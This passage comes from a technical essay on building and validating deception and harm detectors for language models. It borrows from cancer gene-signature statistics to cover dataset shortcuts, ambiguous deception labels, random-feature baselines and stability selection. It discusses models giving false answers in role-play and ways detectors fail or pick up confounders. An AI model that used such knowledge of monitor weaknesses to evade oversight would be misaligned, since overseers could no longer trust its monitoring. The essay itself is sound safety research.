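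Unlike a laboratory's batch effects, this noise has no consistent direction, so a probe can't use it as a shortcut to the label. But it matters when someone has to defend a verdict on a particular transcript. Khatri suggests running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before scoring it. He expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive to the noise than these sentiment and spam probes.

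The builder's own settings can cause a true batch effect. If the deceptive transcripts go through a chat template and the honest ones don't, or the probe reads different token positions in the two sets, the activations will differ systematically.

### Hidden subgroups

Hess, Wei and colleagues (2011) explain in *Lack of sufficiently strong informative features limits the potential of gene expression* that many early breast-cancer signatures got their predictive power largely from two things pathologists already assessed: whether the tumour had the oestrogen receptor, and its grade, a rating of how abnormal it looks under a microscope. Both are correlated with the expression of a great many genes and with the patient's outcome.

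Mosley and Keri (2009), in *Intrinsic bias in breast cancer gene expression data sets*, report that among the 295 patients in van de Vijver's study, the cancer had spread within five years in 47% of those without the estrogen receptor and 24% of those with it. A signature that detected only the receptor would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.60 for the whole group, but 0.50 within either subgroup.

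Hess and colleagues looked for genes that distinguish tumours eliminated by chemotherapy from those that survived it. The expected share of false discoveries in the top ten genes was 0.4% among all tumours but 40% among tumours without the receptor, even though both comparisons used 91 patients.

A signature that relies on a subgroup can fail when the subgroup no longer predicts the outcome. Gruvberger and colleagues found this happened with a signature derived from van 't Veer's data, and advised researchers to analyse tumours with and without the receptor separately. Kim's lower error rate for receptor-positive tumours alone is consistent with their advice.

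Adjusting for a subgroup can also reveal other signals. Mosley and Keri tested how often random 70-gene lists predicted metastasis. When they removed the receptor's influence from every gene, the share of lists that predicted it fell from 62% to 25% in van de Vijver's data. But in a dataset where receptor status hardly predicted the outcome, the share rose from 15% to 33%.

### Shortcuts in detector datasets

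Punctuation can be a confounder for detectors. Researchers often train harm probes on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and most of the Alpaca ones don't. Final punctuation alone therefore separates the two sets almost perfectly, so he removed it from every prompt.

Removing one cue leaves the others. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on the same two sources, also without final punctuation. As a control, he trained classifiers that used only the frequencies of words or short strings of characters, not the activations. He then tested the probes and classifiers on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack.

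| Training data | Test data | AUROC of activation probes | AUROC of text-only classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Mixed harmful and harmless requests | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | 70 same-topic pairs | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Other same-topic pairs | 70 same-topic pairs | 0.980–0.995 | 0.954–0.955 |

With their original thresholds, the activation probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones, because they had learned to rely heavily on topic. In the last row, which covers three of the models, training on pairs restored the probes' ability to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. But the text-only classifiers did nearly as well, so most of the labels could still be predicted from the wording alone. Language models wrote the pairs, and they may phrase harmful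 and legitimate requests differently even on the same topic.

In 83% to 93% of the pairs, the harmful request had the higher score, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. A detector in use has no matched request to compare with, but it can sometimes create a comparison. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a contrast score, the difference between a probe's scores when the replies "Yes." and "No." follow the same context. Anything in the context that raises both scores equally cancels out.

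Response length can act as a shortcut too, especially if the detector uses the highest token score, as Zhang and colleagues' did. If each token of harmless text independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 100-token reply triggers a false alarm about 10% of the time and a 1,000-token reply about 63% of the time. If the deceptive replies in a dataset are longer, such a detector will appear to work even if it can't detect deception.

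The effect of role-play instructions is harder to remove. Builders often obtain false statements by telling a model to play a deceptive character, and honest ones by telling it to be helpful, so the instruction alone reveals the label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) removed this cue by placing both the true and the false answer under the same role-play instruction. But the model would be unlikely to write the true answer in that role, so a probe might respond to how unlikely the text is rather than to whether it is false.

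They tested eight earlier probes for this and two related confusions. In the first dataset, worked examples rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer more likely. In the second, a character privately held a false belief. In the third, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after training on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions.

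If another model or a person wrote the deceptive replies and the monitored model wrote the honest ones, a probe can also succeed by recognising unfamiliar text. It is best to have the monitored model write both kinds of reply. If that is impossible, the same outside author should write both.

### Labels for deception

A hospital can record whether a cancer spread within five years, but researchers have to infer whether a model intended to deceive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed to evaluate a detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

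Behaviour can mislead people without being strategic. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may have only a learned reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model is told about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Role-play also makes the labels ambiguous. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as in a novel. The answer counts as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

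A prompt may also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When Gemini was playing MASK's characters, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, then Gemini wasn't lying when it claimed to be Qwen.

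Some researchers label a model's answers as honest or deceptive based on the reasoning it writes before answering. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models but incomplete, because it labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write it down. A detector trained on these labels may only recognise talk about deceiving.

Von Klinski and colleagues cite these concerns and choose a target that is easier to check. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the model is playing a character. They ask each question five times to establish the ordinary answer. They chose this target because a false claim can harm a user who reads it, regardless of why the model produced it. Smith and colleagues had already objected that labelling falsehoods doesn't settle whether fiction counts as false.

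*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) takes the opposite view of such text. It labels sarcasm, translated lies and a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest, and reports that published deception probes often flag them. Von Klinski and colleagues, however, label a medieval physician's false beliefs as lies. No detector can satisfy both rules, so a builder has to choose one before labelling anything. The first suits a builder looking for models that intend to mislead, and the second suits one trying to keep false claims from users. Either way, the builder should report results on role-play separately.

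Even a few wrong labels matter at strict thresholds. If 2% of the transcripts labelled honest are really deceptive, a perfect detector will appear to raise false alarms on 2% of honest transcripts. Tightening its threshold until the apparent rate is 1% would make it miss about half of the deceptive transcripts. The builder should therefore have someone reread the highest-scoring "honest" transcripts before adjusting the threshold.

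### A checklist for the training data

The order matters because the later steps can't repair a dataset in which the label coincides with something else.

1. **Balance.** Include both labels in every dataset, in the same proportions. Tabulate the label against source, topic, length, system prompt, author and extraction settings. If one of these predicts the label, collect the missing combinations.
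2. **Pair.** Give each deceptive transcript an honest partner with the same topic, instructions and format. Keep partners together when dividing the data, and check that the detector works at one threshold across all pairs as well as within each pair.
3. **Centre.** Subtract each dataset's average only if the labels are balanced within it. Otherwise, include the dataset as a variable when selecting features. Fix the averages for later use before looking at any test transcripts.
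4. **Hold out by source.** Test on whole datasets that played no part in training, in choosing the layer or in setting the threshold. Llorente-Saguer, for example, fitted his directions on AdvBench and Alpaca and kept three other collections for testing.
5. **Test a text-only classifier.** Train it on the same divisions of the data, and also try length, final punctuation and the system prompt alone. If any of these comes close to the probe, return to the first step, or compare them on cases where the text-only classifier fails.

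## Comparing a detector with random features before explaining it

Once a detector works, its builder will usually want to explain it by describing the features it uses. That explanation means little if randomly chosen features would have worked as well. Cancer researchers seldom checked this. In 2011, David Venet and two colleagues did so for breast cancer and found that most random sets of genes predicted survival. Shimoni (2018) repeated the test on other cancers in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*.

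### Most random gene sets predicted survival

Venet's team began with three signatures that have no obvious connection to cancer. They came from studies of how laughter after a meal affects blood cells, where on the body a skin cell comes from, and how social defeat affects the brains of mice. Each split the 295 patients in van de Vijver's cohort into two groups with significantly different survival.

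For every set of genes, the team computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the genes that varies most from patient to patient. They split the patients at the component's median and compared survival in the two halves. The weights don't depend on survival, so overfitting can't explain the result.

They then tested 1,890 published gene sets from all areas of biomedicine. At the 5% level, 67% of these sets were associated with survival, compared with 77% of random sets of the same sizes. The chance of a significant association rose with set size, from 26% for a single random gene to above 90% for a random set of more than 100 genes.

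The team also compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. For 28 of the 47, the association with survival was not significantly stronger than for random sets, and for 11 it was weaker than for the median random set. In a second cohort the associations were weaker, but at least 40% of the 1,890 gene sets were still significantly associated with survival.

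### Cell division was the common signal

The team suspected that random gene sets predicted survival because the expression of so many genes follows cell division (proliferation). To measure proliferation, they started with PCNA, a protein that encircles DNA while a cell copies it. They found the 131 genes whose expression followed that of PCNA most closely in 36 samples of healthy tissue, and used the median expression of those genes as a proliferation index.

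In the breast tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated significantly with this index. A random set of 100 genes therefore contains about 58 that carry some of the signal, and combining them reduces much of their individual noise, as in the earlier example of noisy copies.

The team then fitted a straight line predicting each gene's expression from the index and kept only the variation the line didn't explain. After this adjustment, the published signatures lost most of their association with survival, though a few stayed strongly associated. To check whether the adjustment had weakened the associations merely by damaging the data, the team repeated it with the index shuffled among the patients. The associations stayed intact.

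Other researchers had tried to rule out proliferation by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures. This doesn't work when more than half of all genes carry the signal. Venet's team deleted such genes from a stem-cell signature, and the remaining genes still followed the index far more closely than genes in general.

### Replies, and tests in other cancers

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* raises three objections. The first is that the three unrelated signatures had weak effects. Their hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of the two groups, were 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8, while the median for the 47 published signatures was 3.8. This is a fair point about those three, but 11 published signatures still did worse than the median random set.

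Another objection is that a biological signature predicts a direction, such as worse survival when its genes are active, while Venet's team counted associations in either direction. Requiring the right direction would cut the share of random sets that pass from 90% to about 45%, still well above the 2.5% expected by chance.

The last objection is that random signatures would fail in independent cohorts. It rests on signatures that a computer had optimised on one cohort and that were useless in others. Those signatures were overfitted, but random ones are not fitted to any cohort. Shimoni split the patients in several datasets into random halves. In bladder cancer, 28% of random gene sets predicted survival in a given half, and about 43% of those also predicted it in the other half.

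*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* replies to Venet that, with an empirical p-value, published signatures do beat random ones and most random ones are not significant. If that p-value comes from ranking a signature among random sets, only about 5% of random sets can pass at the 5% level. The reply then accepts Venet's main point, that signatures have to be compared with random sets.

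Some later signatures have passed such a test. *Expression Profiling of Mitochondrial Voltage-Dependent Anion Channel-1 Associated Genes Predicts Recurrence-Free Survival* compares one signature with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size, using patients whose data were not used to build it. The p-values were 0.038 for breast cancer, 0.035 for colon cancer and 0.001 for lung cancer.

Shimoni drew 5,000 random sets of 64 genes for each of 34 datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. Random sets predicted survival more often than expected by chance in 17 datasets, about as often as expected in 10, and less often in 7. The table gives some of the results.

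| Cancer | Random sets that predicted survival | After adjusting for proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of brain tumour combined | 99% | 88% |
| Clear-cell kidney cancer | 82% | 68% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 43% | 6% |
| Liver cancer | 34% | 4% |
| Breast cancer | 21% | 14% |
| Ovarian cancer | 4% | 4% |

Adjusting for proliferation removed the excess only for pancreatic and liver cancer, so proliferation is not the general explanation. Even for breast cancer, it explained less of the excess here than in Venet's data.

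Shimoni suggests that hidden subclasses of patients are often responsible. If a dataset mixes two diseases with different survival, and thousands of genes differ between them, almost any set of genes can tell the diseases apart and so predict survival. The combined brain-tumour dataset is an extreme case. When Shimoni grouped patients by similar gene expression and tested each group separately, 65 of 106 groups from the affected datasets no longer showed an unusual result. But any effect is harder to detect in smaller groups, and 32 of 106 random groups of the same sizes also no longer showed an unusual result.

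### The inference that fails

In many cancer studies, researchers examined a biological process in cells or animals, found genes that reflect its activity, and showed that those genes predict survival in patients. They concluded that the process matters in human cancer.

Venet's team compared this to finding that people live longer in countries with more television sets per household. National wealth increases both life expectancy and television ownership, and giving people televisions would not make them live longer.

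The last step provides almost no evidence if random sets of genes usually pass it too. Suppose a set that drives the disease always predicts survival, but so do 90% of random sets. A successful prediction multiplies the odds that a set drives the disease by only about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9). A test that only 5% of random sets pass could multiply those odds by up to 20. Even then, a set that merely responds to the cause of the disease could pass as easily as one that drives it.

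Venet's team pointed out that none of this makes a signature less useful to doctors. They also stressed that they had not shown that proliferation was the driver.

Someone building a detector would make the same mistake if they found that 100 features detect deception, noticed that many have descriptions such as "persuasion" or "hiding information", and concluded that the model uses those features to deceive. Seven lower-ranked blocks of genes performed as well as van 't Veer's top 70, and a hundred features about cooking might likewise detect deception as well as these do.

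### Five comparisons for a detector

| Comparison | What the builder does | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Scores transcripts along a random direction, without fitting anything | That a typical direction separates the classes |
| Random features with fitted weights | Draws features at random and fits their weights to the real labels | That the choice of features made no difference |
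| Shuffled labels | Shuffles the labels, then repeats the selection and fitting | That information leaking from the test data produced the score |
| Unrelated contrast | Selects features for some other label, then fits their weights to deception | That any active, informative features would do |
| Randomly initialised model | Repeats the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model | That traces of the words are enough, without anything the model learned |

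In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether six models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They built a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts and tested it on 100 real user conversations and 100 questions from the honesty benchmark MASK. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at each model's best layer, while random directions averaged close to 0.5 at every layer.

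That average would be close to 0.5 for any dataset. If a direction has an AUROC of 0.8, the opposite direction has 0.2, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. Individual random directions also do badly when the classes are easy to separate. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the class averages lie 10 units apart, with the difference spread evenly over the coordinates. With enough training data, the formula AUROC = Φ(s/√2) gives:

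| Detector | Gap between classes, s | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted on all coordinates | 10 | nearly 1 |
| Weights fitted on 100 random coordinates | 10 × √(100/4,096) = 1.56 | 0.87 |
| Random direction, typical case | 10 × √(1/4,096) = 0.16 | 0.54 or 0.46 |

A detector that uses 100 carefully chosen coordinates and has an AUROC of 0.88 would look impressive compared with a random direction, but ordinary compared with a detector that uses 100 random coordinates with fitted weights.

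A random direction is a more useful baseline when the sign of the result doesn't matter. Heidari and colleagues also measured how strongly the probe's scores correlated, positively or negatively, with another model's rating of how openly each response mentioned being tested. In four of the six models, the probe's strongest correlation was below the random-direction baseline. The probe distinguished the two kinds of prompt but poorly predicted when a model would mention the test.

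**Random features with fitted weights.** This comparison is the closest to Venet's, but it is more demanding because the weights on the random features are fitted to the labels. Researchers have to measure the spread of the random scores separately for each task. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) fitted linear probes on random subsets of coordinates from 170 vision models and found that the results varied less when a model's representation suited the task.

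**Shuffled labels.** In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models sorted cases into three classes with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91. With shuffled labels, their average accuracy was 0.332, almost exactly chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels by moving each sequence's labels as a block, which preserves any pattern within a sequence. Its control probes stayed at baseline accuracy, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 across three tasks.

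The builder must shuffle the labels before selecting features. Suppose someone ranks 16,384 features on all 200 transcripts, keeps the 100 most strongly correlated with the label, and only then sets some transcripts aside for testing. If the features are independent and follow bell curves, adding up those 100, each with the sign of its correlation, would classify about 98% of the test transcripts correctly even if the labels were random, because the selection had already used the test labels. Shuffling first exposes this error, but it can't expose a confounder such as topic, because it breaks the label's link with topic as well as with deception.

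Features chosen for another purpose are often a harder baseline to beat than random ones, because many random SAE features rarely fire. For example, a builder might select the 100 features that best separate formal from informal text, then fit their weights to the deception labels. If these features detect deception as well as the ones selected for it, the descriptions of the deception features explain very little about why the detector works.

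### Random dictionaries and untrained models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly reports that a probe on a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, classified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but its activations still depended on the words. Accuracy above 50% is therefore too weak a test, and the paper recommends comparing against the untrained network instead.

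In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained and randomised versions of the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters). A language model described each feature from texts on which the feature fired, then used the description to try to recognise where it fired. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for randomised models as for trained ones. When the researchers replaced every word's input with fresh noise, the recognition scores fell almost to chance.

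However, features from randomised models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained models fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. A builder can check which tokens each feature on a list fires on. If a "deception" feature fires only on the word "secret", a text search could replace it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. One version fixed the dictionary directions at random values, another fixed the weights that determine when each feature fires, and a third let the dictionary directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. For each of several concepts, such as sentiment or profession, they used the single best feature as a classifier. At one setting, accuracy was 0.70 for both the fully trained SAE and the one with fixed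 random directions, and 0.65 for the one with fixed firing weights. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

The headline comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. The versions that match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72) allow their directions to move a limited amount during training. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with some other, learned direction. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, a random direction would have a far smaller cosine with the learned one. The fully fixed versions did clearly worse at editing facts (around 0.6). Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

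*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports that reading. Chanin built artificial activations from known features so that he could check how well each SAE had recovered them. Two common tests gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained. Classification with a few features was the most reliable test he examined, but nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on its simplest tasks, even though their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Similar scores for a trained and a random dictionary can therefore mean that the test is too easy.

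### Ranking one detector among 1,000 random ones

Suppose a builder has chosen 100 features from a dictionary of 16,384, fitted a classifier on training transcripts, and measured an AUROC of 0.91 on separate test transcripts. To see whether the choice of features mattered, the builder can do the following:

1. Define the pool. If 4,000 features fire often enough in the training transcripts for the selection method to have picked them, draw only from those.
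2. Draw 100 features at random from the pool, 1,000 times. Fit a classifier to each set using the same training transcripts, the same method and the same way of tuning it.
3. Score all 1,001 detectors on the same test transcripts. The training transcripts won't do, because selection inflates the chosen features' performance there.
4. Count the random detectors that do at least as well as the chosen one. If there are r of them, the p-value is (r + 1)/1,001.

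In this invented example, the random detectors have an average AUROC of 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.025, and 23 of them match or beat the chosen detector's 0.91. The chosen detector therefore ranks 24th of 1,001, with a p-value of 0.024, so the selected features probably do work better than random ones. But random features already score 0.36 above chance on average, compared with 0.41 for the chosen detector, so explaining these 100 features would account for at most a small part of why detection works. If 300 random detectors had reached 0.91, the chosen detector would be just as useful, but its builder would have no reason to single out these features.

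The rank can depend on how the builder draws the random sets. If the chosen features fire on 20% of transcripts and the pool's features typically fire on 2%, part of the chosen features' advantage may come from firing more often. The builder can remove that part by matching each chosen feature with a random one that fires about equally often. The builder should also repeat the ranking using the true-positive rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, since the order may differ on that measure.

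A detector can still rank well because of a confounder. For example, features for the topic of the deceptive transcripts would also beat random features. Venet's adjustment can help. The builder measures the suspected signal, such as role-play, removes its linear relationship with every feature, then refits and reranks all 1,001 detectors. Repeating this with the signal's values shuffled among the transcripts shows how much the adjustment itself damages the data. Following Shimoni, the builder can also rank the detectors separately within each type of transcript.

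### From prediction to mechanism

The features in a detector that beats all these baselines are unusually informative about the label, but the model may not use that information. Suppressing the features while the model runs can test whether it does, but this test also needs random baselines, since any large enough change can disrupt a model.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pushing a model's activations along probe directions for properties such as intention changed how much blame the model assigned. It compared the effect with those of two controls, a random direction and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. Both controls used the same layer, token position and size of change.

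*The Point of No Return* (2026) tests whether certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry a model's commitment to deceive. It replaces those heads' activations with ones from honest text. One control changes random heads spread over the same layers, in case any disturbance to those layers would stop the deception. Another inserts activations from other deceptive texts, in case activations from any other text would stop it.

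A builder can rank interventions in the same way as detectors. This means suppressing the 100 chosen features, then many random sets whose removal changes the activations by the same amount, and comparing how often the model still deceives. The intervention and detector rankings may disagree, since some directions predict well but steer weakly. Conversely, Heidari's probe predicted poorly which responses would mention being tested, but pushing activations along its direction made four models mention testing more often.

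Suppressing the features may have no effect even if the model was using them, because of the redundancy described earlier, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. Removing a single direction therefore "is not a necessity test", as the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* puts it. The builder should train a new probe after the removal. If the new probe works almost as well as the old one, as it did in Llorente-Saguer's experiment, the information is still available to the model.

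## Combining selections made on many resamples

A list of 100 features can beat random lists and still change when its builder collects new transcripts. One remedy from statistics is to repeat the selection on many random parts of the data and keep the features that are selected most often. Repeating the selection takes little compute for a detector, because the builder runs the language model only once on each transcript and reuses the stored activations.

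### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, describe a procedure that works with any selection method. Applied to a detector, it goes as follows:

1. Draw half of the transcripts at random.
2. Run the selection method on that half and note which features it picks.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each feature, compute its selection share, the fraction of halves from which the method picked it.
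5. Keep the features whose share reaches a threshold τ, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried this on 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could carry information about vitamin production. They selected genes with the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights and therefore sets most of them to exactly zero. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes selected were all unshuffled. When the researchers also randomly varied the penalty on each gene, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

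Real data would be harder. The shuffling also broke the link between the six genes and any others that normally rise and fall with them, so few other genes could be selected in their place.

### A limit on rarely chosen features

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, changed the first step by drawing the halves in complementary pairs. Each random division of the data supplies two halves with no case in common, so 50 divisions supply 100 halves. This lets them prove an upper limit on how many unreliable features get selected.

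Suppose the method picks a given feature from a random half with probability π. The two halves of a pair contain different cases, so if the cases are independent, the method picks the feature from both halves with probability π². Now suppose the feature's selection share is 0.8. The method then picks it 1.6 times per pair on average, which is possible only if it picks the feature from both halves in at least 60% of the pairs. In general, a share of τ requires this in at least 2τ − 1 of the pairs. The fraction of such pairs averages π², and a quantity that is never negative and averages π² can reach 2τ − 1 with probability at most

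π² / (2τ − 1).

For a feature with a small π, the square makes this tiny. Let p be the number of features and q the average number that the method picks from a half, and call a feature rarely chosen if its π is at most the average, q/p. Adding up the probabilities for all such features gives

expected number of rarely chosen features kept ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1)p).

With 16,384 features, 100 picks per half and a threshold of 0.8, the bound is 10,000 ÷ (0.6 × 16,384), or about one. The table shows how it changes with the number of picks and the threshold.

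| Features picked per half | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

Doubling the number of picks quadruples the bound, so the bound gives no protection when a method picks too many features. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026), a software package for small scientific datasets, picks every feature with above-median importance and uses a threshold of 0.7. q is then half of p, and the bound allows 62.5% of all the features to be rarely chosen ones.

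In the example with 16,384 features, "rarely chosen" covers only features that the method picks in fewer than about 0.6% of halves. A feature with a π of 0.3 falls outside this category and can still be in the final selection up to 15% of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.6).

Meinshausen and Bühlmann had derived the same formula as a limit on irrelevant features, which is what a builder would prefer. But their version assumes that the method does no worse than guessing and that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, so the method is equally likely to pick any of them. SAE features don't fit the second assumption, since some fire on a fifth of the transcripts and others never fire. If only 4,000 features fire often enough for the method to pick them, a builder who wants to limit irrelevant features this way should set p to 4,000, which raises the bound to about four.

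A high threshold also doesn't guarantee that the procedure keeps good features. Shah and Samworth prove a matching limit on how many often-chosen features the procedure drops, but the limit holds only for thresholds below 0.5.

The bound is a worst case, and mild assumptions tighten it. If the fraction of pairs in which the method picks a rarely chosen feature in both halves has a single-peaked distribution, the limit in the example falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Shah and Samworth tested a still tighter version on 40 colon tumours and 22 samples of normal tissue, allowing at most 0.5 rarely chosen genes on average. When the method picked eight genes in each half of the data, they kept an average of 1.1 genes under the worst-case bound, and the resulting classifier was wrong on 21.7% of test samples. Under the tighter bound, they kept an average of 5.1 genes, and the error fell to 15.8%.

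All versions of the bound require independent cases. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), which extends the method by adding random noise to the measurements, also requires that selection on each half, including the choice of settings, use no information from outside that half. The earlier rules for dividing transcripts between two builders therefore also apply to each pair of halves.

### Interchangeable features split the vote

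Suppose two features carry almost the same information about deception. The lasso usually selects only one of them, because the other then adds almost nothing to the model. It picks the first on about half of the resamples and the second on the rest. Each has a selection share near 0.5, so a builder who sets the threshold at 0.8 discards both, even though the lasso picked one or the other every time. A weaker feature with no near-duplicate can reach 0.85 and be kept.

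Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that the lasso behaves this way in a simple case with two noisy copies of one signal. They also simulated 200 cases with 100 features. Ten features were close copies of a strong hidden signal, ten carried weak signals of their own, and eighty were noise. Any one of the ten copies would have been the best single choice for prediction, but many weak features had higher selection shares. For most list lengths, stability selection predicted worse than the lasso alone.

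A method that ranks features one at a time can pick both members of a pair, so two copies do little harm. Large groups of copies still do harm, because there are too few places for all of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good noisy copies and 70 places, the method picks each copy in 7% of halves on average. Only about two of the thousand would, by luck, be picked in at least 80% of halves.

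Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, also draw a random subset of the features for each run, so a feature is sometimes available when those interchangeable with it are not. If each run makes a random half of the features available, and the builder counts only the runs in which a feature was available, each member of an interchangeable pair is selected in about 0.75 of those runs instead of 0.5, which is still below 0.8. With ten interchangeable features, the share is only about 0.2.

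Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already suggested measuring the share of resamples in which the method picks at least one member of a set of related features. For the interchangeable pair, this share is close to 1. Faletto and Bien develop the idea, which requires knowing which features are related.

### What combining achieved on gene data

Abeel, Helleputte and colleagues (2010) reported the most encouraging result on gene lists in *Robust biomarker identification for cancer diagnosis with ensemble feature selection methods*. They used recursive feature elimination, which trains a support vector machine on all the genes, drops the 20% with the smallest weights, and repeats with the rest until few remain. They ran this on 40 bootstrap samples of the training data and summed each gene's ranks. On four datasets of 45 to 102 tissue samples, combining the rankings raised the stability of the lists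 by up to almost 30% and improved classification by about 15%.

Abeel and colleagues measured stability by comparing lists from random 90% subsets of the same patients. Two such subsets share about 90% of their patients, so, as with Ein-Dor's overlapping groups, the gain is little evidence of how stable the lists would be at a second hospital. The starting method, which eliminated genes in repeated rounds, was also unusually unstable. Ranking all the genes in a single step gave far more stable lists, though combining improved those too. Abeel and colleagues did not compare their method with a test that scores each gene separately.

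Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, made that comparison. They ran each of eight selection methods once on all the training data and also on 50 bootstrap samples, combining the 50 results by each of three rules. The simplest method was the t-test, which divides the difference between a gene's averages in the two groups by the uncertainty in that difference. The researchers used four breast-cancer cohorts of 125 to 286 patients, measured on the same type of chip, and selected 100 of 12,065 genes each time. The table gives the AUROC for predicting metastasis with a classifier that assigns each patient to the group with the nearer average profile.

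| How the researchers chose the genes | Selected once | Average rank over resamples | Stability selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lasso | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Recursive feature elimination | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Relative entropy | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| At random | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Combining never beat a single t-test. The differences were small compared with the variation between test sets, and no method was significantly better than choosing genes at random. Results were similar when the researchers chose genes in one cohort and tested them in the other three. A single t-test then averaged 0.64, and combining gave 0.64 or 0.65.

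The t-test also gave the most stable lists of any method that was at least as accurate as random choice. Combining made recursive elimination more stable when the two groups of patients overlapped by 80%, in line with the earlier result, but not when the groups had no patients in common. Stability selection did not make the lasso's lists significantly more stable either. Haury and colleagues concluded that combining did not clearly improve the best methods, although Barnard cites their study as showing that ensemble methods are consistently more stable than a single ranking.

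The t-test gains so little because a feature that correlates strongly with the label in the whole dataset will also correlate strongly in most halves. Its selection share therefore rises and falls with its correlation in the full data, and sorting the features by share gives nearly the same order as ranking them once. In the earlier sample-size model with an assumed V of 0.02, a builder with 1,000 transcripts who picks 100 features from each half would find about 45 with a share of at least 0.8, roughly the same 45 that have the strongest correlations in the full data. Stability selection still helps the builder decide where to cut the ranking.

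Recursive elimination and the lasso can benefit more because a small change in the data can determine which of two similar genes they keep. Averaging over resamples smooths out these switches. It can't remove the effect of which patients happened to join the study, because every resample comes from the same patients.

### Averaging probes

Probe directions have no votes to count, but a builder can average them. Suppose each of two builders trains K probes, each probe on its own examples, and scales every direction to length 1. Let c be the typical cosine between any two of the probes. When a builder adds up K directions, the squared length of the sum is

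K + K(K − 1)c,

because each direction contributes 1 and each ordered pair of different directions contributes c. The product of one builder's sum with the other's contains K² pairs and equals K²c. Dividing by the squared length gives the cosine between the two averages:

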